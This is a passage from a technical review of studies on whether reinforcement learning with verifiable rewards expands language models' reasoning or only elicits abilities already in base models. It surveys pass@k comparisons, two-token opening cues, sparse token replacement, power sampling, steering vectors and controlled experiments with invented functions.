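| GRPO, 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
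| GRPO, 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| GRPO, 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

They treat the base model's pass@256 as a ceiling for the trained models' pass@1. All six algorithms fall 41 to 45 points short of it, so none comes close to making the model reliable on all the problems the base model occasionally solves.

These figures give weaker support to the claim that reinforcement learning narrows what a model can solve. Three of the six algorithms ended level with the base model or slightly above it at k = 256, and all six ended above it on an easier test set. The clear loss came with longer GRPO training. Between steps 150 and 450, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, but on new problems it rose only about three points and pass@256 fell more than four. This looks at least partly like ordinary overfitting.

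Yue and colleagues also asked whether the base model could have written the trained model's solutions. They used perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts a text better. It equals e raised to the average of −log P over the tokens, where P is the probability the model gave each token. A model that gives every token a probability of 0.8 has a perplexity of 1.25. They collected 16 responses from each model to each of two AIME problems. The trained model's responses had low perplexity under the base model, similar to that of the responses the base model was most likely to write. They conclude that the trained model's reasoning paths were already present in the base model.

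Two problems are a small sample, and an average over tokens can hide an unlikely but decisive step. Suppose a solution has 1,000 tokens and the base model gives 999 of them a probability of 0.9. If it gives the remaining token a probability of one in a million, the perplexity rises only from 1.11 to 1.13, even though the base model would almost never take that step.

By contrast, a distilled model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs, scored well above its base model at every k. Pass@k can therefore detect when training expands the range of problems a model can solve. Yue and colleagues attribute this expansion to reasoning patterns from the stronger model, and they leave open whether reinforcement learning at a larger scale could also produce one.

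### Why training might be unable to add solutions

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, give a theoretical reason to expect these results. They define a model's support on a problem as the set of correct solutions to which it gives a probability above zero. A solution with zero probability never appears among the model's attempts, so training cannot reward it. They state as a theorem that the trained model's support must lie inside the base model's. If so, the trained model could do no better than the base model when both have unlimited attempts.

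The argument assumes that some solutions have a probability of exactly zero and that the model learns only from its own current attempts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that these conditions rarely hold. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so every correct solution is in its support and the theorem does not rule out any of them.

A second version replaces zero with a small cutoff, such as one in 10,000. If training keeps the model close to the base model, solutions to which the base model gives a probability below the cutoff stay improbable. The limit on a solution's probability after training includes the term √(2δ), where δ is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model is from the base model. When δ reaches 0.5, this term equals 1 and the limit permits any probability. Some training recipes, including DAPO, have dropped the penalty that keeps δ small.

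A revised version of the paper analyzes idealized training that makes every correct solution to a problem more likely by the same factor. Under such training, pass@k cannot fall at any k. In the two-problem example, weighting correct answers a hundred times more heavily would raise both success rates from 1% to about 50%, and the curves would never cross. Real training departs from this ideal, which is why the trained model fails on some problems the base model could solve.

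One likely reason for the losses is that each group contains only a few attempts. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) describes a simple model in which training can settle on a wrong approach before a rare correct one turns up. It predicts losses on problems that the base model solves only occasionally. If this explanation is right, the losses come from sampling too few attempts, not from an inherent limit of reinforcement learning.

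### Right answers from wrong reasoning

A base model that makes 1,000 attempts may reach some right answers by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inflates pass@k for base models. It proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. The estimator is the same as for pass@k, except that c, the number of correct attempts, includes only those that meet both conditions.

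Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and checked some solutions by hand. Of 25 grade-school problems that the base model solved in under 5% of attempts, 24 had at least one correct chain of thought. For the AIME, they first removed problems that the model could sometimes answer without any working. Of the hardest problems that remained, the base model had at least one valid solution to five out of six, leaving aside an ambiguous case. The trained model had valid solutions to four out of six.

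One of the base-model solutions printed as correct shows how difficult it can be to judge whether a right answer comes from sound reasoning. The problem asks how many of a town's 900 residents own all four of certain items. The model sets up the right equation, but then adds the four ownership figures to get 1,924 instead of 2,024 and subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so the model arrives at the correct answer, 73.

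Wen and colleagues needed to check far more solutions than people could read, so they used an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model to assess each chain several times. They compared the DAPO model with its 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model. The base model caught up as before under ordinary pass@k, but under CoT-Pass@K the trained model stayed ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME at every k up to 1,024. The 2025 exam is the better evidence because it appeared after the base model's training data ended. The advantage was less apparent on two easier test sets, and there was no improvement on Minerva.

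Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the final answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 20% of a model's chains are correct, and a correct chain leads to the right answer 90% of the time and an incorrect one 10% of the time. The average reward is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26, and its standard deviation is about 0.44. In GRPO, correct chains then have an average advantage of (0.9 − 0.26) / 0.44, or about +1.46, while incorrect ones average about −0.36. Training favors correct reasoning as long as it leads to right answers more often than incorrect reasoning does. Wen and colleagues accept that this condition can fail and that the result covers only the training problems. When they repeated DAPO's training, many right answers to the easier training questions still came from flawed reasoning after 180 training steps.

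The AIME results are evidence that reinforcement learning added something, at least within 1,024 attempts. But they depend on the judge, a distilled reasoning model that may rate fully written-out solutions above a base model's terser ones. Lucky answers also can't easily explain the programming results of Yue and colleagues, since a program has to pass a whole set of tests.

### Problems that start out unsolved

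ProRL, a 2025 project by Liu, Diao and colleagues at NVIDIA, challenged the pattern more directly. They started with a small Qwen model distilled from R1, rather than a base model, and trained it for longer and on a wider range of tasks than earlier studies had. They reported gains even on tasks where the starting model had failed no matter how many attempts it made. For *The Invisible Leash*, Wu and colleagues, including Ximing Lu and Yejin Choi from the ProRL team, retested the ProRL model with many more attempts.

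| Task | Attempts | Starting model | After ProRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring a graph with 20 vertices | 1 | 0% | 88% |
| | 256 | 29% | 100% |
| | 4,096 | 90% | 100% |
| Boxnet, a planning puzzle | 1 | 2% | 10% |
| | 16,384 | 35% | 49% |
| Family relationships | 1 | 14% | 84% |
| | 1,024 | 100% | 88% |

With 256 attempts, the starting model seemed unable to solve 71% of the graph problems, but that share fell to 10% with 4,096 attempts. On the planning puzzle, the trained model was still well ahead after 16,384 attempts. On family relationships, it could no longer solve some problems that the starting model could.

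Some of the starting model's failures were due to formatting. In a set of dice puzzles, for example, it often wrote fractions in a notation that the checking program did not accept, whereas ProRL's training had included puzzles from the same collection. Wu and colleagues had to clarify the prompts and make the program less strict to compare the two models fairly.

Outside that puzzle collection, they tested both models on 3,404 problems in mathematics, science, programming and other subjects. The ProRL model solved 36 problems that the starting model never solved, and failed to solve 163 that the starting model did solve. Losses also exceeded gains in the five other language models for which they give detailed counts, although the closest result, 23 losses and 16 gains, could easily be due to chance.

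Later results show a different balance. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what a program should do. The model had learned from examples of the task before reinforcement learning. Given 256 attempts at each of 300 problems, the reinforcement-trained version solved 33 that the earlier version did not, and failed only one that the earlier version solved. The earlier version's pass@256 (85.7%) was below the trained version's pass@8. At equal k, the gap between the two versions narrowed from 13.0 points at k = 128 to 10.6 at k = 256, so more attempts might have reduced it further.

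Yue and colleagues suggested that models might learn more by interacting with an environment over several steps. So far, the evidence for this from agents that search for information is weak. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), training raised the number of problems solved within 64 attempts from 77 to 81 on one set of search questions, with five gained and one lost. *KARL* (2026) reports a larger gain, in which the trained agent did better with two attempts than the starting model did with 16. It presents this as evidence of new abilities, but 16 attempts are too few to show whether the agent gained any. In the two-problem example, the trained model is also far ahead at k = 16, even though training didn't enable it to solve any new problems and only made it lose some it could solve before.

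Another approach is to help the model with the problems it cannot solve. GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) therefore sampled 256 attempts at each problem to find the problems at the edge of a model's ability. A teacher model then wrote solutions to 20 of these problems, half just inside the edge and half just beyond it. The student model trained briefly on these solutions, then continued with GRPO on problems of suitable difficulty. The team repeated this cycle three times with each of five models.

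The five starting models had failed to solve 538 test problems in total within 256 attempts. Curriculum training made 226 of these solvable, which would leave 312 unsolved. The actual total afterwards was 350, so the models must also have lost the ability to solve 38 problems that they could solve before. Curriculum training raised average pass@256 by 9.8 points, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point.

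This gain cannot be credited to reinforcement learning alone, because the teacher's solutions add a small amount of distillation and the main comparison lacks a model that received only those solutions. The starting scores are also suspiciously low. One of the five models is the same distilled reasoning model that Wen and colleagues used to judge AIME solutions, yet Cai and colleagues report that it scored 0% on the 2024 AIME with one attempt and 16.7% with 256. A limit on response length or a formatting problem may have lowered its score. If so, some of the 226 problems were already within the models' reasoning ability before training.

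### Gains hidden by losses

In late 2026, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) described the field as largely settled on sharpening, another name for the elicitation reading. In its own experiment, with a one-billion-parameter model on grade-school arithmetic, pass@256 did not shrink. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), from a month earlier, treats the question as unresolved and lists work on both sides.

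The two sides may be looking at different parts of the same process. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that one success in a group of eight suggests a success rate of around 1/8, at which 256 attempts would almost certainly include a success. Further training on that problem cannot noticeably raise its pass@256, but it can still concentrate the model on a few favored approaches and reduce its chances elsewhere. Most of the training therefore goes to problems where pass@256 is already near its maximum.

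Chen and colleagues tested the idea on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, which they trained on the same problems 20 times. Between the fifth pass and the twentieth, average pass@1 on two harder test sets rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Some problems that the base model had not solved in 256 attempts became solvable early in training, but the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they restricted training to problems where every attempt had failed, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A model trained with standard GRPO would learn nothing from these problems, but their setup gives a failed attempt a reward of −1, which can push the model away from approaches that don't work.

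This is good evidence that a fall in total pass@256 can conceal real gains, but it doesn't show when the gains occur. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) proposes nearly the opposite order, in which training first narrows what a model can solve and then, if it continues long enough, expands it. That would fit ProRL's long training. But when Wu and colleagues followed a small distilled model through 300 steps of DAPO, the balance of problems gained and lost on an olympiad set kept getting worse, from 13 gained and 22 lost at step 30 to five gained and 61 lost at step 300.

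The number of successes a model encounters may matter more than the number of training steps. In puzzles for very small models, *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) found that a run had a 50% chance of learning a rare action when about 35 groups of attempts were expected to include a success with it. By that measure, whether reinforcement learning finds something new depends partly on the training budget.

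*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) reconciles the two sides in another way. It argues that performing each step more reliably can let a model find solutions it previously could not, as in the earlier example of a 20-step problem. A pass@k curve counts only complete solutions, so it cannot show whether the model has learned any new steps.

### Base models without examples

Yue and colleagues left worked examples out of the prompts so that in-context learning would not affect the comparison. The base models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical text. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 34.5% of 500 competition problems on a single attempt and 96.2% within 256 attempts.

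Defenders of the in-context-learning account can cite this as evidence that reinforcement learning adds little. But the less it adds, the more the base model must already have been able to do, which is a problem for another part of the account. Lu and colleagues found that the largest GPT-3 base model did no better than chance on grade-school word problems when given no examples, and Bonial and colleagues hold that a base model needs examples to guide it until instruction tuning provides a substitute. The Qwen model solved much harder problems with neither examples nor a separate instruction-tuning stage. If it learned to do so from text prediction alone, its ability looks emergent.

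Defenders of the account could reply in two ways. The first is that the prompts asked the model to reason step by step, which Lu and colleagues already regard as a form of context. But such a request gives little guidance, because it contains nothing about how to solve the problem. The second and better reply is that the model may have trained on this kind of task. Qwen's training data are not public, and Wen and colleagues could not tell whether its base model was reasoning through the easier test problems or recalling solutions to them. A model that has seen many questions followed by worked solutions during mid-training depends less on examples in the prompt, and its success would not count as emergent under Lu and colleagues' definition.

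But mid-training also weakens the case that reinforcement learning adds little. A base model that has already learned from a great deal of worked reasoning may leave less for reinforcement learning to add, so the result may not hold for a model without that preparation. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) supports this. The experiments began from checkpoints saved during text prediction. When the model was trained on written solutions and then by reinforcement learning on the same questions, pass@1 improved, with little or no benefit at larger k. When reinforcement learning came directly after text prediction, both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. Thirty-two attempts are not many, though, and the checkpoint without reinforcement learning might have caught up with more.

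*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* found a related pattern in synthetic problems. Reinforcement learning helped most when the earlier training text had included a limited number of difficult problems, raising pass@128 on still harder ones by more than 22 points. It helped only a little when that text had already covered such problems thoroughly.

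## Recovering the gains with small changes to the base model

Repeated sampling can show that a base model sometimes reaches the trained model's answers, but not what training changed so that the model reaches them on the first attempt. To find out, researchers make a small change to the base model and measure how much of the trained model's advantage it reproduces:

recovery = (changed model's score − base score) / (trained model's score − base score)

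If the base model scores 40%, the trained model 80% and the changed base model 70%, the change recovers 30 of the 40 points, or 75%.

If a very small change to the base model recovers most of the gain, this suggests that the base model already had much of the ability. For example, an opening word that is the same for every problem cannot contain the solution to any of them, so if the model solves more problems after that word, the ability to solve them must come from its existing weights. The inference is weaker for changes that bring in information from the trained model, as some do.

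### Two opening tokens

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, fixed only the first two tokens of a base model's response and let the model write the rest. They gave it no worked example and did not change its weights. For Olmo-3-7B, starting with a period and two line breaks, followed by "Okay", raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 78%. The same base model scored 75% after training by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, again about the level of the trained version. The openings also helped on three other mathematics tests, including the 2024 AIME. On a programming test, the opening helped Olmo but not Qwen.

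The team chose these openings without looking at correct answers. They listed the 20 two-token openings that each base model was most likely to write, sampled 16 answers to each of 30 problems after each opening, and kept the opening whose answers agreed with each other most often. For Olmo, this choice came within 1.1 points of the best of 500 openings they tested.

The probability of a response is the probability of its opening multiplied by the probability of the rest given that opening, and reinforcement learning could change either factor. In these models it mostly changed the probability of the opening. The probability of the cue rose from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. After the first two tokens, the base and trained models made similar predictions when given the same preceding text. When the Olmo base model continued openings that the trained model had written,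 it matched the trained model's accuracy.

The cue also lengthened Olmo's responses from an average of 4,800 tokens to 6,700, which gives the model more room to reason, but length cannot explain the whole gain. Some other openings produced responses twice as long as the cue's and still scored below the base model with no fixed opening. When Wang and colleagues cut all responses off at the same length, the cue was ahead at every limit from 1,000 tokens up.

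They found no effective cue for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B among the openings they tried, and they suspect that the models' training data explain the difference.

### Editing the training data

Wang and colleagues could test that suspicion because Olmo's training data is public. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in Olmo's mid-training data. They took a checkpoint from before mid-training and retrained it on 10 billion tokens, once with the original data and once with "okay" replaced by "chicken" throughout.

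With the original data, starting a response with "Chicken" gave 2.4% accuracy on MATH-500. In one case the model generated a problem about chicken nuggets instead of answering the question. After the edit, the same opening gave 37.2%, nearly the same as "Okay" (38.3%), and the model still used "chicken" for the bird and the food in other contexts. These scores are far below 78% because the retraining used a tenth of the usual mid-training data. A full-length run showed the same effect at higher accuracy.

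Opening a response with "Okay" still improved accuracy after the team removed the word from the mid-training data, probably because it already did so before mid-training. However, the probability that the model would write the word unprompted fell from 0.15 to about one in two million. In a further edit, the team replaced "Question:" with "Okay," in short question-and-answer documents. The model then responded to an "Okay" opening by writing another question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

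Instructions can acquire their effect in the same way. The team replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose", the name of a children's game, and retrained the model. Accuracy with the instruction "Think duck duck goose" rose from 6% to 17%, about the same as with "Think step by step" (15%). The scores are low, but the new phrase improved accuracy even though it doesn't describe a way of reasoning.

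The effect of a cue depends on its position in the response. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph raised accuracy from 38% to about 70%, but inserting it at the start of the third to sixth lowered accuracy to between 23% and 30%.

### Borrowing some of the trained model's choices

On harder problems, the opening seems to matter less. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, tested several changes on 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. They used Qwen3-4B-Base and a version they had trained with GRPO on data with duplicates of the test problems removed.

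The main technique was sparse token replacement. At each position, the base and trained models both process the response so far. If their most likely next tokens differ, the program inserts the trained model's token. Otherwise, the base model continues as usual. The program inserted a token at about 4% of positions, and the first inserted token was always "Alright".

| Change to the base model | Accuracy, one attempt | Solved within 16 attempts |
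|---|---|---|
| None | 10.0% | 30.0% |
| Start with "Alright" | 13.2% | 35.0% |
| Start with "Alright", then use the base model's own top token wherever the models differ | 14.7% | 36.7% |
| Use the trained model's token wherever the models differ | 18.4% | 43.3% |
| Trained model, for comparison | 19.3% | 40.0% |

Sparse replacement recovered about 90% of the gain, and replacing only the opening word recovered 35%. On MATH-500, sparse replacement recovered at least 86% of the gain for each of three models: this one, a larger Qwen model and a small Llama model.

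Changing a few tokens can have a large effect because the model generates the rest of its answer from text that includes them. Small gains in reliability also compound over a long solution, as in the earlier 20-step example.

But 4% of a response that averages 6,217 tokens is about 250 tokens, far more than a two-token cue, and the trained model chose each one for the problem at hand. The base model's own top choices at those positions help much less, as the table shows. Most of the replacements that Zhang and colleagues examined were ordinary changes of wording, but simple rules could not reproduce their effect. Forcing the word "Wait" at fixed kinds of places cut accuracy to 4.5%. The experiment shows that the gain depends on relatively few token choices, but it is weak evidence that the base model could already make those choices.

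Sparse replacement is also relevant to why base models overtake trained ones when both have many attempts. With 256 attempts, it solved 67.5% of the problems, compared with 61.4% for the trained model and 61.6% for the base model. A model can therefore make the trained model's useful choices without losing as much variety. Sparse replacement's advantage over the base model could be due to chance, but its advantage over the trained model probably isn't.

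The two papers disagree about the opening, and neither isolates the reasons. The two teams used different models. Most AIME problems are much harder than those in MATH-500, but difficulty cannot be the whole explanation, because Wang and colleagues also found large gains on the 2024 AIME. They allowed responses of up to 31,744 tokens, whereas Zhang and colleagues stopped at 8,192, which may not leave enough room for the deliberation that an opening sets off. Wang's team also searched for the opening that worked best with each base model, while Zhang's team copied the trained model's habitual first word. Finally, recovery depends on the trained model used for comparison, because there is less to recover if reinforcement learning improved the model only a little.

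### Sampling from a sharpened model

If reinforcement learning only makes a model's likely responses more likely, a better sampling method might do the same without training. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, proposed power sampling, which raises the probability of each complete response to a power, usually the fourth, and rescales the results to sum to one.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens the choice of each token separately. Suppose a response can begin with token A or token B. A leads to a single response with probability 0.4, and B leads to three responses with probability 0.2 each. Ordinary sampling chooses A 40% of the time. Squaring the probabilities of the first token gives 0.4² = 0.16 for A and 0.6² = 0.36 for B, so A's share falls to 31%. Squaring the probabilities of complete responses gives 0.16 for A and 3 × 0.2² = 0.12 for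 B, so A's share rises to 57%. Power sampling therefore favors a first step that leads to one likely response over one that leads to many less likely ones.

The method builds a response by repeated revision, because no program can list every possible response. It writes a block of text, picks a random position, rewrites everything after it, and accepts or rejects the new version based on the base model's own probabilities. It then adds another block and repeats the process. On MATH-500, this took about nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

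A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model specialized in mathematics scored 49.6% on MATH-500 with ordinary sampling, 74.8% with power sampling and 78.5% after reinforcement learning with GRPO. Lowering the sampling temperature alone raised the score to 69.0%, which is about two thirds of the improvement from GRPO. On a programming test, power sampling scored 57.3%, slightly higher than the 53.7% of the GRPO model, which had trained only on mathematics.

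Zhang and colleagues repeated power sampling with a baseline that already used a lower temperature. On MATH-500, the method recovered only 18% to 27% of the gain. On the AIME, it gave no consistent improvement over ordinary sampling, and the share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%.

Part of this failure may come from the sampler. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Sample Where You Struggle*, point out that revising at random positions wastes computation where the next token is almost certain and explores too little where the solution could branch. But Zhang's team tried revising only at positions where they expected reinforcement learning to have changed the model most, and accuracy stayed at 9.8%. So far, the evidence that sharpening alone can explain the gain is good for moderately difficult problems but poor for the AIME.

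### Steering vectors

A model represents the text so far as long lists of numbers, called activations. Adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the activations can push the model toward a particular behavior. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) used such vectors to separate a model's ability to do a reasoning step from its ability to choose when to do it.

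They sorted the sentences in each reasoning model's chains of thought into between 5 and 15 types, based on the model's activations. For each type, they found a vector that made the base model write that type of sentence. As the base model wrote, they compared its next token with the reasoning model's. Where the two differed, they used the reasoning model's activations to choose which vector to add to the base model's activations.

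With four models trained by reinforcement learning, this recovered about 76% of the gain on average, with vectors added at roughly 5% to 12% of tokens. With four distilled models, it recovered only 11%. When Venhoff and colleagues chose the type of step at random, recovery fell to 20–28% in the two models they checked. They conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use steps it already knows, while distillation teaches new ones. They acknowledge that the low figure for distilled models could also mean their method failed to find suitable vectors.

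Knowing when to check a result or abandon an approach is a large part of solving a hard problem, but the conclusion depends on treating it as a small addition. In this experiment, the trained model supplied that knowledge throughout. The vectors also recovered a smaller share of the gain where training had improved scores most. On a held-out set of competition problems, they raised the 32-billion-parameter base model's score from 65.7% to 80.6%, while the trained model scored 95.9%, so they recovered about half the gain.

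### Training 13 numbers

In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to train only 13 numbers, which occupy 26 bytes. These numbers control an adjustment built from directions already present in the model's weights. Accuracy on the grade-school math problems of GSM8K rose from 76% to 91%. Training the same 13 numbers to imitate written solutions raised it to only 83%.

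Twenty-six bytes cannot store a method for solving word problems, so the method must come from the frozen weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the model already has the knowledge and that only its style of response has to change, perhaps toward longer answers. They attribute reinforcement learning's advantage over imitation to how little information a reward contains. A right-or-wrong reward provides at most one bit per attempt, whereas a written solution includes many irrelevant details that imitation also trains the model to reproduce.

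The starting model had already been instruction-tuned, so this did not test a base model. Much of the 15-point improvement may come from the prompt or the answer format, because elsewhere in the paper the same starting model scores 88.2% on GSM8K and a version with 13 trained numbers scores 91.8%. The technique also recovers less of the gain on harder tests. For a Qwen model specialized in mathematics, 392 trained numbers recovered about 70% of the average gain over six tests but only half of the gain on the 2024 AIME. Llama models generally needed about ten times as many trained numbers as Qwen models to reach the same performance.

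### Random rewards

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that reinforcement learning can improve a model even when the rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) examines why. If a coin toss decides each reward, correct and incorrect attempts both have an expected advantage of zero in GRPO, so the rewards contain no information about which attempts were right.

One explanation is that GRPO's cap on changes in a token's probability favors tokens that are already likely, so random rewards would strengthen whatever the model usually does. That helps if its usual approach works but may otherwise do nothing or cause harm, which would explain why the effect appears in only some model families. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes a compatible mechanism, in which capped updates mainly change how spread out the model's predictions are. A rival explanation is that some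 models had already seen the test problems in their training data, and reinforcement learning helps them recall the answers.

The gains also depend on how far the base model's text-prediction training has progressed. *Probe with Participation Trophies* applied reinforcement learning to successive checkpoints of OLMo 2, a predecessor of Olmo 3. Early checkpoints barely improved, even with correct rewards. Later ones improved, but only with correct rewards. With checkpoints from mid-training, some runs with random rewards also reached high accuracy.

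Studies are hard to compare because their settings differ. *Exploration vs Exploitation* reports that one later study cut responses off at 1,024 tokens and used a learning rate one-fifth of Shao's. Still, some of a model's improvement under correct rewards may not depend on the rewards being correct, and a comparison run with random rewards can show how much.

### Changes inside the model

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (Du, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tracked internal features, which are patterns of activation that often correspond to something recognizable in the text. In a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, a short period of reinforcement learning mainly strengthened features for formatting, such as paragraph breaks and the symbols around formulas.

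The team scored each answer twice, once strictly, requiring a correct answer inside the required markers, and once leniently, requiring only a correct answer. Training raised the strict score from 5.0% to 17.5% but the lenient score only from 27.5% to 30.8%, so most of the apparent gain came from presenting answers in a form that the grading program could read. Adding the strengthened features to the original model raised its strict score to 19.2%.

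In a related model, the team found 29 GSM8K problems that the trained model got right and the base model got wrong when it always chose its most likely token. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 random attempts. This fits the elicitation reading, but the problems were easy for the base model, which solved them on 23.5% of single attempts. At that rate, 64 failures in a row would be extraordinarily unlikely.

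The evidence from inside models is mixed. Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) report in *Thinking Sparks!* that further training brings into use new attention heads, the components that let a model draw on earlier text. Distillation and training on written solutions brought in many new heads, most of which stayed in use. In a small Qwen model, GRPO brought in fewer, and these went in and out of use as the reward fluctuated. Park and colleagues conclude that GRPO mainly improves the use of existing pathways. But GRPO brought in many more heads in a small Llama model, which they think may be because it started out weaker at mathematics.

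These heads existed in the base model too, and "new" means only that they became important to the output. The comparison also used each model's own typical opening, such as "Okay, so I have this problem" for the reasoning models, so some of the differences may come from the wording rather than the training. Disabling the new heads in a distilled 1.5-billion-parameter model lowered its score on the 2024 AIME from 30.0% to 26.6%, a difference of one problem. In the 7-billion-parameter version, disabling them raised the score from 40.0% to 53.3%. The results for distillation are suggestive, but the paper provides little evidence that reinforcement learning creates new mechanisms.

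### Longer training and larger gains

None of these experiments tried to reproduce a gain as large as DeepSeek-R1-Zero's on the 2024 AIME, and their models have at most 32 billion parameters, about a twentieth of R1-Zero's size. Many of the training runs were short, and much of the testing used problems that the base model could already solve fairly often. Zhang's study used the hardest problems, and its trained model still failed four fifths of the time. Wang and colleagues caution that multi-stage training may add abilities that a cue cannot bring out.

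Formatting cannot explain the gains from longer training, even in a small model. When Du and colleagues continued for another 2,000 steps, the lenient score rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. They also identified a group of features that the trained model needed for arithmetic. Disabling them cut its lenient GSM8K score from 35.8% to 24.2%. But forcing the same features on in the base model recovered only about six of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added in that comparison. The features stayed active throughout a solution in the trained model but faded in the base model, and a fixed addition could not reproduce this sustained activity, although it could supply the formatting.

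### Whether a cue is in-context learning

In-context learning in the narrow sense does not describe what happens after "Okay", because the word contains no example or instruction. Like the repeated-sampling results, this result is hard to reconcile with Bonial and colleagues' view that base models need examples, since two uninformative tokens were enough for Olmo to match its reinforcement-trained version.

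Their broader account, context-directed extrapolation, fits much better. It holds that the context selects patterns from the training data, and the chicken experiment comes close to demonstrating this directly. When Wang and colleagues changed which documents a word appeared in, the word's effect changed too. They also compared the model's activations with those for its training documents. The activations moved closer to those for synthetic reasoning traces after "Okay" and to those for short question-and-answer texts after "Answer". The "duck duck goose" result also supports Lu and colleagues' view that a request for step-by-step reasoning is a form of context.

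But the cue selects a way of working, and the model still has to find the solution. The same two tokens precede geometry and counting problems and don't indicate which theorem to use. The experiment cannot show whether the model then extends familiar patterns or applies a general method. Resemblance to reasoning text also doesn't guarantee success. Starting with "Problem" moved the activations toward documents about reasoning, but accuracy was only 6.3%. In one response, the model listed the steps of a solution without calculating the answer.

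Du and colleagues made a more direct comparison between examples and reinforcement learning, using a small Qwen model.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model, no examples | 39.6% | 36.0% |
| Base model, with examples | 74.8% | 45.2% |
| Trained model, no examples | 76.0% | 61.4% |
| Trained model, with examples | 73.2% | 45.0% |

On grade-school problems, giving the base model examples recovers 97% of the gain from reinforcement learning, and giving them to the trained model adds nothing. The in-context-learning account predicts this substitution, although examples also show the model how to present its answer, which may explain part of their effect. On competition problems, examples recover only 36% of the gain. Reinforcement learning may have added something there, or examples may be a poor way to bring out what the model can do. On the same test, a two-token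 cue recovered all of Olmo's gain.

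## Controlled training on tasks whose ingredients are known

Nobody can list everything in a typical base model's training data. If the model fails at a problem in 256 attempts but solves it after reinforcement learning, the method may still have been in that data. If the base model succeeds in one of those attempts, it may have recalled the solution. Several groups have therefore built artificial tasks and controlled what a model learns before reinforcement learning starts. They need this control to say that the earlier data did not contain an ability.

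Researchers fully control what a model has been trained on only if they train it from scratch, which in practice means using a very small model. Otherwise, they can teach an existing model something invented, such as functions with meaningless names. This works with larger models, but they keep whatever general habits they picked up from ordinary text and code.

### Composing invented functions

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) taught 25 functions to the instruction-tuned model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each function changes a string of letters and has a name like func_16. One removes repeated neighboring letters, so "tihess" becomes "tihes". Others sort the letters, delete the vowels or append a reversed copy of the string.

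In the first stage, the team gave the model each function's code, asked it to work out outputs and kept its correct solutions. They then permanently removed the code from the prompts and trained the model on about 116,000 of these examples, so that it had to memorize what each function did.

In the second stage, the model saw the functions' names but not their definitions. The team split the functions into two groups, trained the model on one group and tested it on combinations from the other. Some versions of the model practiced single functions and others pairs, such as func_2(func_16(x)). In reinforcement learning, the reward depended only on whether the final string was right. Another version, trained for comparison, repeatedly attempted the same pairs and learned by imitating its own correct solutions.

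| Second stage of training | Accuracy on two functions | Accuracy on three functions |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on single functions | under 25% | near 0% |
| Reinforcement learning on pairs | 64% | 27% |
| Imitation on pairs | 15% | at most 2.6% |

Reinforcement learning on pairs of functions also raised accuracy on combinations of four from 1% to about 15%, although the model had never practiced more than two. More attempts did not close the gap between the starting model and the trained one on deep combinations. On combinations of five, a version trained on both single functions and pairs beat the starting model by about four points with one attempt and about 25 points with 1,024. On one and two functions, the gap shrank with more attempts, as Yue and colleagues found in mathematics. Yuan and colleagues suggest that standard benchmarks show this pattern because base models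 can already do most of what the benchmarks test.

The version that practiced single functions is the most informative comparison. It reached about 90% on single functions, so if composing two of them required only getting each one right, it should have solved about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of pairs, but it solved fewer than 25%. The second function often receives a longer or stranger string than the first, which makes it harder, but the errors suggest that the main problem was composition. The team had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro classify this version's failures on compositions of three functions. It attributed more than half to ignoring the composition and most of the rest to misreading the nesting. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model no longer ignored the composition, and its most common error was to get a single function wrong.

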